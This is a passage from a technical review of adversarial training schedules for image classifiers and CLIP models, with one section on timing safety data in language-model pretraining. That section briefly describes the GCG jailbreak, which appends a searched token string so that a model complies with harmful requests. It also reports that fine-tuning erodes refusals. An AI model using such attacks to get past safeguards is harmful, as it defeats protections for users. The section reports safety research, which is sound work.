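Melis and colleagues gradually increase the weight of the certified loss along with the attack budget. The rest of the loss trains the network's predictions on attacked images to match an adversarially trained teacher's predictions on clean images. For a final budget of 8/255, the certified loss reaches a weight of 0.5. If both increased linearly, the weight would be 0.25 and the budget 4/255 at the halfway point. They also initialise the network's weights so that the ranges grow at a constant rate through the layers, and apply a regulariser while the budget is increasing, to control the bounds early on.

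The finished network had 53.7% clean accuracy, 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. The teacher was more accurate on clean images (73.6%) and under AutoAttack (42.0%), but a verification program could not prove the teacher's robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Melis and colleagues did not train a network without a ramp, so the only support for using the ramp is that the early bounds are loose and that ramps are common practice. Their experiments also do not show whether 120 epochs are necessary, or whether the special starting weights would allow a shorter ramp.

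### A ramp compared with a hard switch

The closest comparisons for ordinary adversarial training come from different papers. Each row below gives the change relative to training with the full-strength attack from the first epoch in the same paper. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Schedule | Source | Clean accuracy (points) | Robust accuracy (points) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-epoch budget ramp | Pang and colleagues | +0.3 | 0.0 | almost none |
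| Rising number of PGD steps | Wang and colleagues | +0.8 | +0.1 | 9% |
| Switch after 20 of 100 epochs | *Ignition Phase* | +0.9 | +0.1 | 17% |
| Switch at about 55% of training, WideResNet | Gupta and colleagues | +1.1 | +1.2 | 47% |

The attacks used to measure robustness, the networks and the learning-rate schedules all differ, so the small gaps in accuracy mean little. These results give no evidence that a gradual start produces a better network than a sudden one.

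The difference in compute is clearer. In a 110-epoch run with ten-step PGD, each batch needs 11 passes. Training on clean data for 20 epochs and then switching to the full attack saves 16.5% of all passes. Starting with no attack and adding one step every two epochs, so that the attack reaches ten steps at epoch 20, saves 9%. Raising the perturbation budget over 20 epochs while keeping the attack at ten steps saves less than 1%, because only the first epoch needs no attack.

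A fair test of accuracy would compare a ramp over $R$ epochs with a hard switch to full strength at epoch $R/2$, since both reduce the total attack strength over training by about the same amount. Until someone finds a difference, the hard switch is the better default at 8/255 on a ResNet, because it takes less compute and is just as simple. The case for a ramp is stronger at large perturbation budgets, on vision transformers and in certified training, where the full-strength objective can stop a network from learning in its first epochs.

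A long ramp can cause the same underfitting as a late switch. On the 200-epoch step schedule with cuts at epochs 100 and 150, a ramp over 120 epochs would reach the full budget with only 3% of the summed learning rate left. The certified schedule avoids this by keeping the learning rate high for 79 epochs after its ramp ends.

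## Pretrained models: adding robustness during pretraining or fine-tuning

Most people who need an image classifier now fine-tune a large pretrained network, called a backbone, on their own images instead of training from random weights. Nearly all widely used public backbones were pretrained only on clean images, so anyone who wants a robust classifier must either use adversarial examples during fine-tuning or find a backbone that was pretrained with them.

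A pretrained backbone usually has to learn a new task as well as robustness, unlike in the fine-tuning experiments of Jeddi and colleagues. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, by Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), covers this harder case. A full-strength attack from the first epoch can stop the network from learning the task at all, and increasing the attack strength gradually matters far more than it does for a ResNet trained from scratch.

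### Delayed learning of the new task

Ngnawé and colleagues used six backbones without robust pretraining. Four were pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs: two vision transformers (ViT and Swin) and two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50). The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, were pretrained with CLIP, which trains a network to match web images with their captions.

The researchers gave each backbone a new output layer with random weights, then trained all the weights for 50 epochs on one of five datasets: Aircraft (100 variants), Cars (196 models), Cub (200 bird species), Dogs (120 breeds) or Caltech-256 (257 classes of varied objects). The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

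The first experiments compared clean fine-tuning with full-strength adversarial fine-tuning on Swin and ViT. Even a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. In the worst cases, clean accuracy fell below 5%. The loss depended more on the task than on the backbone. It was small on Caltech-256 and very large on Aircraft, whose classes look very similar.

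The training curves show that the networks started learning late. Ngnawé and colleagues defined the delay as the number of epochs before clean validation accuracy exceeds 5%. Clean fine-tuning passed 5% almost immediately. Fine-tuning with the attack at 4/255 took about 10 epochs on Caltech-256, 25 on Cars and more than 30 on Aircraft. The correlation between the delay and the loss of clean accuracy was above 90%.

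Part of this correlation is built in, because the networks that never exceeded 5% accuracy have both the longest possible delay and almost the lowest possible accuracy. But a long delay should do harm in any case, because the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. Ignoring a short warm-up, a network that starts learning at epoch 25 of 50 has about 18% of the summed learning rate left, and one that starts at epoch 30 has about 10%. Starting the attack too early can therefore also cause underfitting, because the network learns the task too late.

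Why the network gets stuck is less clear. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the attack distorts the features the task needs. On Cars, Swin's clean and adversarial losses were nearly equal for the first 20 epochs, which suggests that its output hardly depended on the image. A network that gives all 196 car models the same probability has a loss of ln 196, or about 5.3, on every image, and no attack can raise it. For a fragile backbone with a random output layer, moving towards a constant output like this may be the quickest way to lower the adversarial loss. The very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD also ended up with a constant output.

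### Epsilon-Scheduling

The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the network learn the task first and then raises the budget slowly. For a target budget $\epsilon_g$, the budget at epoch $t$ is $\alpha(t)\,\epsilon_g$, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With the paper's hinge epochs, $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$, a 50-epoch run at a target of 4/255 goes as follows:

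1. In epochs 0 to 11, fine-tune on clean images.
2. From epoch 12, raise the budget by 0.16/255 per epoch. It reaches 1.28/255 at epoch 20 and 2.88/255 at epoch 30.
3. From epoch 37 to the end, train at the full 4/255.

Ngnawé and colleagues based the two hinges on Swin on Aircraft, the worst case in the first experiment. There, clean fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and the average delay under the full attack was about 37 epochs. They used the same two hinges for every backbone and dataset.

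The table gives Swin's results at 4/255. The number before each arrow is for the full budget from the first epoch, and the number after it is for Epsilon-Scheduling.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 → 73.8 | 4.8 → 32.0 |
| Cars | 60.2 → 84.7 | 29.7 → 43.2 |
| Cub | 72.3 → 82.3 | 41.9 → 41.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0 → 85.4 | 57.2 → 56.4 |
| Dogs | 61.9 → 72.7 | 26.9 → 24.3 |

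Clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of the six backbones and the datasets. Robust accuracy rose a great deal where the full attack had kept the network from learning, and stayed level or fell slightly elsewhere. Training with the full budget throughout gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations at 4/255, but in only three at 8/255 (two according to the paper's text, three according to its table), because at 8/255 it nearly always failed. The CLIP backbones gained the most. On Cars at 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt went from 2.8% clean and 1.6% robust accuracy to 90.9% and 74.1%.

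The schedule matters much less when the pretraining data already covers the task. Imagenette consists of ten easy ImageNet classes, all of which were in Swin's pretraining data. Swin reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy when fine-tuned with the full 4/255 attack from the start, compared with 98.6% and 85.5% under Epsilon-Scheduling.

The small losses of robust accuracy may come from the short time spent training on full-strength attacks. This period, the last 13 epochs, is a quarter of the run but has only about 3% of the summed learning rate. The network can still adjust during these epochs, and it has already trained on gradually stronger attacks for 25 epochs, so this is less severe than a hard switch to adversarial training with 3% of the summed learning rate left.

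These results hold up under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where the scheduled Swin networks on Aircraft and Cars lost at most 1.2 points compared with APGD. The full-budget baseline is less certain, though not by nearly enough to explain a gain of 66 points. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the full-budget runs and reused them for the schedule, which should favour the full-budget runs. But they limited the search to 30 minutes per combination and selected for clean accuracy, so a longer search might have prevented some of the failed runs. The paper also reports clean accuracies of both 13.2% and 6.5% for the full-budget Swin on Cars at 8/255, so failed runs may vary quite a lot.

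### What the hinge epochs change

Ngnawé and colleagues tried other hinges for Swin on Cars. Each cell below gives clean and then robust accuracy.

| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Target 4/255 (%) | Target 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 36.2 / 10.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 / 29.5 | 4.2 / 2.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
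| 12 | 12 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 / 24.8 | 81.0 / 12.1 |

The rows with $T_1=T_2$ are hard switches. After a hard switch at epoch 12 or 25, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance level and never recovered. Twelve clean epochs followed by a ramp worked well, so the sudden jump caused the collapse, not the clean phase.

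The collapse is surprising because hard switches worked in nearly all the experiments on networks trained from scratch. In *Ignition Phase*, a small pretrained vision transformer also did not collapse after a hard switch on CIFAR-10. The learning rate, which was still about 86% of its peak at epoch 12, may have caused the collapse. The slow start in Jeddi and colleagues' learning-rate schedule may have prevented the same problem in their fine-tuned networks.

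Lack of time could also contribute to the collapse. Under the full attack from epoch 0, networks needed about 25 epochs to start learning Cars. If a switch at epoch 12 sets the network back to the beginning, it would start learning again around epoch 37, when almost none of the summed learning rate is left. A longer run, or a switch with a temporarily reduced learning rate, would show which explanation is right. The collapse comes from one backbone on one dataset, so the experiment would also be worth repeating on a ResNet.

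The recommended hinges were not the best ones on Cars. Ending the ramp at epoch 30 instead of 37 raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points at 4/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Ending it at epoch 50, so that training never spends a full epoch at the target budget, lowered robust accuracy by 7.4 points and left clean accuracy unchanged. Even when a schedule has to start with small perturbations, the model needs some training at or near the target budget to become robust.

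Ngnawé and colleagues also drew a random budget between zero and the target for each epoch. On average this is half the target, the same as under Epsilon-Scheduling, which has 12 epochs at zero, 25 rising epochs and 13 at the full target. At 4/255 on Aircraft, Swin reached 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy with random budgets, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% with the schedule. The CLIP ConvNeXt reached 8.1% clean and 3.9% robust accuracy on Cars with random budgets. The order of the budgets therefore matters a great deal, not just their average.

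An automatic version starts the ramp once validation accuracy has settled to within 2% for five epochs, then raises the budget until the end of training. It avoided the failures, with 73.3% clean accuracy for Swin on Aircraft. Robust accuracy there was 29.4%, 2.6 points lower than with the fixed hinges, and on Cars the gap was 4.8 points. Moving $T_2$ to epoch 50 caused a similar loss, so an automatic start probably needs a fixed end to the ramp.

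### Expected robustness

A schedule that raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy is hard to judge. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore propose a single measure, expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}(f)=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon(f)\,d\epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon(f)$ is the accuracy of network $f$ under an attack with budget $\epsilon$. In practice they measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255 this gives

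$$\frac14\Big(\frac{A_0}{2}+A_1+A_2+A_3+\frac{A_4}{2}\Big)$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy at $i/255$. Consider two made-up networks:

| Budget (× 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (%) | 80 | 68 | 55 | 42 | 30 | 55.0 |
| Network B (%) | 62 | 58 | 54 | 49 | 44 | 53.5 |

For network A, the sum is 40 + 68 + 55 + 42 + 15 = 220, and a quarter of that is 55. Network A has the higher expected robustness, although network B is correct far more often at the full budget.

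Expected robustness makes sense as a measure if the size of the perturbation is unpredictable and small perturbations are as likely as large ones. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by 4/255 has no reason to change it by less, and against that attacker network B is better by 14 points. Expected robustness can rise even when robust accuracy falls. On Dogs, Epsilon-Scheduling raised Swin's expected robustness from 44.2% to 48.5% but lowered its robust accuracy by 2.6 points. It raised ConvNeXt's expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2% but lowered its robust accuracy by 5.3 points.

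Expected robustness rose in all 30 combinations at both budgets. This is good evidence that the schedule improves the overall trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't mean that all 30 networks became harder to attack. Anyone who uses the measure should also report clean accuracy and accuracy at the full budget. The measure can also give large perturbations more weight, and if all the weight is on the full budget, it is the same as robust accuracy.

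### Whether robust pretraining is indispensable

Earlier work on robust fine-tuning mostly assumed a robust backbone. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2023) did not apply their TWINS method to non-robust backbones, arguing that "robust pre-training is indispensable to downstream robustness". Hua and colleagues (2024) drew a similar conclusion from a method that first freezes the backbone and trains only the new output layer on attacked images. The method failed badly on a non-robust backbone.

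That failure can easily be explained without assuming that robust pretraining is necessary. If an attack can move the frozen features almost anywhere, a new output layer on top of them has no stable input. The experiment shows that this particular method needs a robust backbone, but a method that updates all the weights may not, because it can change the features themselves.

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust backbones, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for three versions of ConvNeXt at 4/255.

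| Pretraining | Budget in fine-tuning | Aircraft (%) | Caltech-256 (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ImageNet | Full throughout | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Clean, ImageNet | Epsilon-Scheduling | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| Clean, CLIP | Epsilon-Scheduling | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | Full throughout | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |

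With the schedule, the clean ImageNet backbone matched or exceeded the robust one in clean accuracy on all three datasets, but its robust accuracy was still 24 points lower on Aircraft, 11 on Cars and 6 on Caltech-256. Robust pretraining is therefore not necessary for a usable and fairly robust classifier, but it is a large advantage.

On the Cars dataset, the CLIP backbone, which had no adversarial pretraining, beat the robust ImageNet backbone by 5.7 points. Calling adversarial pretraining "indispensable" is therefore too strong, even for high robustness. The CLIP backbone had learned from about two billion captioned images, so the amount and variety of clean pretraining data may partly make up for the lack of adversarial pretraining, although it did not on the other two datasets.

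A robust backbone also changes the choice of schedule. When Ngnawé and colleagues applied Epsilon-Scheduling to the robust ConvNeXt on Aircraft, clean accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 62.0% to 49.7%. With the robust Swin, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 6.6. The schedule's twelve clean epochs probably destroyed some of the robustness from pretraining. If the backbone is already robust and robustness is the aim, the attack should usually be at full strength from the start of fine-tuning.

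### Adversarial pretraining of vision-language models

CLIP models are well suited to studying whether to add robustness during pretraining or afterwards, because many other systems reuse them. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. It can classify images without further training ("zero-shot") by choosing the class whose description fits the image best. LLaVA and similar models connect the image encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture.

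Most work on making CLIP robust fine-tunes the pretrained image encoder. TeCoA trains it to match attacked ImageNet images with descriptions of their classes. FARE trains it without labels to keep the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean one. Adversarial pretraining is much rarer because it often adds five to ten times the compute of standard pretraining, which already takes a lot.

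Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, pretrained the image encoder adversarially from the start and called the result ΔCLIP. The attack changes the images in a batch so that they match the wrong captions. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Image size (pixels) | Attack | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2-step PGD | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
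| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3-step PGD | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4-step PGD | 8/255 | 128 million |

Even here, the attack grew stronger during training, and the text encoder was pretrained on clean data and then frozen. The next table compares zero-shot accuracy, first on clean images and then under attack at 4/255. EuroSAT is a dataset of satellite images.

| Model | Adversarial training | ImageNet (%) | Cars (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | EuroSAT (%) |
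|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | None | 76.6 / 0 | 79.4 / 0 | 94.9 / 0 | 61.4 / 0 |
| TeCoA | Fine-tuning | 74.9 / 42.5 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 78.4 / 29.7 | 22.5 / 6.5 |
| FARE | Fine-tuning | 70.8 / 35.4 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 18.2 / 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | Pretraining | 74.8 / 60.0 | 91.7 / 88.0 | 95.1 / 68.0 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

ΔCLIP was far more robust on every dataset except the satellite images, and kept nearly all of its clean accuracy on the photographs. The fine-tuned models did reasonably well on ImageNet, which they had trained on, and much worse on other datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning overfitted them to ImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) makes the same criticism of label-based fine-tuning methods in general.

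However, timing is only one of many differences. ΔCLIP is a larger model, takes larger input images, and trained on a different and larger collection of web images, with machine-written captions and a captioning loss added. The data alone can matter a lot on Cars, where a clean CLIP model trained on another public web collection scored 89.6%, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

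Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that the fine-tuning data matter too. They kept the timing the same but fine-tuned on a million captioned web images instead of ImageNet with class labels, using the same kind of loss as in CLIP's pretraining. They tested a small CLIP model on 14 datasets at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
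|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adversarial training | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| Web images and captions | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| The same, with two added penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 |

The penalties keep the network's features and predictions on attacked images close to those on clean images and to those of the original CLIP. Changing the data and loss gained about three points on each measure, and the penalties added another 1.5 and 2.8 points. Captioning the ImageNet images and using the pretraining loss on them also helped, but less than using web data. Adding more web data helped further. So some of ΔCLIP's lead probably comes from the variety of its data, and better fine-tuning could recover part of that lead. But the gains at 1/255 are much smaller than the gaps between ΔCLIP and the fine-tuned models at 4/255.

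The results of Xing and colleagues are also a good reason to test such models with more than PGD. The fine-tuning method TGA-ZSR scored 37.9% under ten-step PGD, second only to the best version of their own method, but 0.07% under AutoAttack.

The strongest hint that timing itself matters comes from a failed run. Besides pretraining, Wang and colleagues applied the attack while training LLaVA to follow instructions about images. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the resulting model "completely crashed". With ΔCLIP, the same step raised accuracy on a question-answering test from 41.1% to 52.4% at a budget of 8/255. To them, this suggests that adversarial pretraining is important. But Ngnawé and colleagues saw classifiers fail under the same conditions, when a non-robust backbone faced a full-strength attack while learning a new task. Increasing the attack strength gradually prevented those failures,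 and nobody seems to have tried that with LLaVA.

For most users the choice depends on compute. ΔCLIP took about a week to train on a cluster of specialised chips, while Xing and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a single graphics card. Many systems can also share one robust encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and then puts it into LLaVA in place of the original, because separate adversarial fine-tuning for every task would take too much compute.

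A fair test of timing would keep ΔCLIP's model, data and losses but remove adversarial training from the first stage only. The two later stages, which would stay adversarial, contain 11% of the training samples. If the resulting model were nearly as robust as ΔCLIP, most of the extra computation for adversarial pretraining would be unnecessary.

### Safety interventions in language-model pretraining

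A similar timing question arises for language models, though the training is quite different. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, and later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can easily undo this. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, put safety material into the pretraining text and varied when it first appears.

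This is not adversarial training in the min-max sense. No attacker searches for the worst input against the current weights, and the model simply learns to predict text that the researchers prepared in advance. Attacks appear only in the tests. The interventions were:

- **Rephrasing.** Another language model rewrites harmful passages so that they keep the useful facts and explain the dangers.
- **Refusals.** The most harmful passages become conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the reply declines it, often with a safer alternative.
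- **Tags.** A special marker for unsafe content appears at random places in harmful text, at about 5% of the token positions. (Tokens are the words and word pieces that the model reads.)

The tags enable SafeBeam, a safety-aware decoding method. It keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half with the highest predicted probability of being followed by the marker. Standard decoding samples each token from the ten most likely ones.

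Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They began the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens (0, 120 or 360 billion). A fourth model never received them.

Before safety material is introduced, the model trains on "safe-only" data, from which the researchers have removed harmful passages. The fourth model therefore had filtered data throughout. With a later start, a model trains longer on filtered data before it sees any harmful material, even in rewritten or tagged form. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained on unfiltered text first and added safety material later, which is closer to common practice.

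The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, using four standard benchmarks for the tuned models. They also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that, added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". The paper plots the attack success rates but doesn't give them in a table, so its results are best read as rankings.

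| Test | Safest start, standard decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under standard decoding, the safest model was usually one trained only on safe text for a period before the interventions began. With SafeBeam, interventions from the start worked best, except against GCG. The model that never received interventions was the least safe after pretraining, so filtering out harmful text was worse than explaining it. The abstract's claim that earlier interventions generally make models more robust is true compared with no interventions, but it leaves out the differences between starting at 0% and starting at 20%.

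Amount and timing also change together in this experiment. A model that starts at 0% trains with safety material mixed into all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% has it mixed into only 240 billion. SafeBeam depends on how well the model has learned to predict the marker, so it may work better with an early start simply because the model has trained on more tagged text. The results under standard decoding are better evidence for an effect of timing. Amount can't explain them in the same way, because the models with less safety material did better than the model with the most. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same number of safety tokens, packed more densely when the start is late.

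Early interventions did little harm to helpfulness. Under standard decoding, models whose interventions began 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining complied with harmless requests slightly more often than the other models. With SafeBeam, early-start models refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful when they did respond.

Sam and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using the models' internal activations. The classifier worked better the earlier the interventions began, especially with tags. This fits the SafeBeam results, though the tags are partly meant to have this effect, since a model can predict them only if it distinguishes the two kinds of text.

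Repeating the pretraining could change how 20% and 60% rank against 0%, because the paper appears to have only one run per setting. The error bars under standard decoding come from five rounds of sampling, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs. Each run took 32 high-end GPUs six to seven days, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. The models are small by current standards, and the tests cover general harms such as toxicity and dangerous advice, not specialised risks such as help with biological weapons.

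## Choosing a schedule and testing it

No start epoch suits every network, so anyone who wants to delay adversarial training has to choose one by experiment. For a single network, that search takes more compute than the delay saves.

### A procedure

1. Fix the threat model (the changes an attacker may make) and the compute budget. Decide how much clean or robust accuracy is worth giving up.
2. Train a baseline adversarially from the first epoch. Tune its learning rate and weight decay, and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.
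3. Choose a hard switch or a ramp to suit the model, the attack and the initial weights.
4. Try a few start epochs, all before the first learning-rate cut.
5. Plot clean and robust accuracy on training and held-out images.
6. Adjust the start epoch or the learning rate after the switch, changing one at a time.
7. Test the chosen network and the baseline with strong attacks, on images that played no part in the choice.

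For the first step, *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) proposed maximising robustness while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within a fixed limit. A trainer who mainly wants to save time can instead choose the latest start that keeps clean and robust accuracy within set limits of the baseline. In the *Ignition Phase* sweep, robust accuracy was highest with 10 clean epochs, but the 0.3-point lead could easily be chance. The latest start within half a point of the baseline was after 30 clean epochs.

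The second step needs the most care because ordinary settings can matter more than the start epoch. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, can use averages from the current batch or stored ones. Using the stored averages while generating attacks raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 1.0 point and its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2. Someone who changed this setting and the start epoch together could easily credit the gain wrongly to the clean phase.

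AutoAttack is too slow to run on every checkpoint. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 40-step PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss for most of its measurements. This attack gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack and takes much less compute, so it is a reasonable way to test on held-out images while searching for a schedule.

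For the third step, the evidence in earlier sections suggests these schedules as a first attempt:

| Situation | Schedule |
|---|---|
| ResNet with random weights, multi-step attack at 8/255 | Hard switch after 10–30% of training |
| Vision transformer with random weights, or a large budget | Budget ramp |
| Certified training | Long ramp, then many epochs at the full budget |
| Network already trained on clean images of the same task | Hard switch with a restored learning rate |
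| Clean-pretrained backbone, new task | Clean period, then a budget ramp |
| Robust backbone, when robustness is the priority | Full-strength attack from the first epoch |

The automatic switch rule is an alternative to a fixed start epoch, but it needs tuning too.

### A 100-epoch search on CIFAR-10

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical current setup, training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The SGD learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epochs 75 and 90. The table adds a hard switch to this setup and assumes that a clean epoch takes 25 seconds and an adversarial one 90, the times Li and colleagues measured for their delayed ResNet-18 runs.

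| Start epoch | Adversarial epochs | Seconds | Time saved | Summed learning rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,000 | – | 100% |
| 10 | 90 | 8,350 | 7% | 87% |
| 20 | 80 | 7,700 | 14% | 74% |
| 30 | 70 | 7,050 | 22% | 61% |
| 50 | 50 | 5,750 | 36% | 35% |

The five runs take 37,850 seconds, or about 10.5 hours. Training the baseline alone would take 9,000 seconds (2.5 hours), so the search adds 28,850 seconds. If epoch 30 is best, the search has already produced the finished network, and each later run with the same schedule saves 1,950 seconds. It would take 15 such runs to make up the added time, or 45 if epoch 10 is best.

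More generally, suppose the search tries $k$ start epochs besides the baseline, with clean shares $s_i$, and selects a share $s^*$. If a clean epoch takes a fraction $r$ of the time of an adversarial one, the number of later runs needed is

$$n=\frac{k-(1-r)\sum_i s_i}{(1-r)\,s^*}$$

With the four delayed starts above and $s^*=0.3$, this gives 14.8. Even if clean epochs took no time ($r=0$), it would still be 9.7. A slower attack therefore does not justify the search, because it makes the search runs take longer too.

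A search isn't worthwhile for anyone who needs only one network and wants to save compute. Comparing the baseline with a single start at epoch 20 takes extra time, which the savings from six later runs make up for. Using epoch 20 without any comparison saves 1,300 seconds immediately, but a loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. A full search makes sense when the trainer will reuse the schedule many times, or when a gain in accuracy is worth the compute.

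### Cheaper searches

The four delayed runs can start from one shared clean run, with the network saved at epochs 10, 20, 30 and 50. This saves only 1,500 seconds, because the adversarial epochs take up nearly all the training time.

Shorter search runs save more compute. Suppose the trainer compares the five starts in 50-epoch runs, with every start and every learning-rate cut moved to half its original epoch, and then trains the best one at full length. If the 30% start is best, its savings make up for the compute used in the search after nine later runs instead of 15. But short runs are more prone to underfitting, so they can make a late start look worse than it would be at full length.

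Another option is to compare schedules using a weaker training attack. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) trained three networks with thousands of combinations of settings, including different shares of clean training, and checked whether attacks with fewer steps gave similar results to twenty-step PGD. With five or ten steps, the correlation was always above 80% and usually above 90%. With FGSM, it was weaker, falling as low as 53%, especially for robust error at larger perturbation budgets, where catastrophic overfitting is more likely.

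On ImageNet, five-step PGD cut the median training time by 42% compared with twenty-step PGD. Mendes and colleagues also let an automatic search method vary both the number of epochs and the number of attack steps in each trial. On SVHN, it found equally good settings 2.1 times as fast as when it varied only epochs. Five-step PGD is therefore sensible for ruling out poor start epochs, but the final candidates should still be trained with the full attack.

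### Adjusting the schedule after the first runs

The curves show which setting to change. If a run shows signs of underfitting, the trainer can start the attack earlier or keep the learning rate high for longer after the switch. If robust accuracy on held-out images peaks and then falls, the first remedy to try is early stopping, since a run with a delayed attack can also overfit. If accuracy drops to chance level at the switch and stays there, a ramp or a temporarily lower learning rate may help. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training requires changing the training attack itself.

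Suppose the example run that starts adversarial training at epoch 50 is two points less robust than the baseline. Moving the first learning-rate cut from epoch 75 to 85 would raise the sum of the per-epoch learning rates after the switch to adversarial training from 2.66 to 3.56. If robustness recovers, the updates were probably too small, and a later start may still be usable. The baseline would need the same change for a fair comparison.

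Mendes and colleagues tested whether clean and adversarial training need separate settings. In 16-epoch runs, they let the learning rate, momentum and batch size differ between the two phases. On average, the best result improved by 9% for clean error and 5% for robust error. These are relative reductions, so a robust error of 50% would fall by 5% to 47.5%. The best result could not have got worse, because the larger set of combinations includes every combination with equal settings. Part of the gain may come from having more results to choose from.

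Separate settings also increased the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. Choosing the start epoch first and then trying one or two other learning rates after the switch takes fewer runs. In the combinations with the largest gains, the adversarial phase used lower learning rates and smaller batches. But the only learning rates tested were 0.1 and 0.01, so this result does not support switching when the rate has almost reached zero.

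### Controls that isolate timing

Besides starting adversarial training later, a delayed run has fewer adversarial epochs than the baseline and uses less compute, and its adversarial phase misses the early part of the learning-rate schedule. Each control below removes a different confound, with a start at epoch 30 as the example.

| Control | How to apply it | Confound removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal total epochs | Compare 30 clean and 70 adversarial epochs with 100 adversarial epochs | More weight updates in one run |
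| Equal adversarial epochs | Compare the same delayed run with 70 adversarial epochs from random weights | A shorter adversarial phase |
| Equal compute | Compare it with 78 adversarial epochs from random weights | Extra training time in one run |
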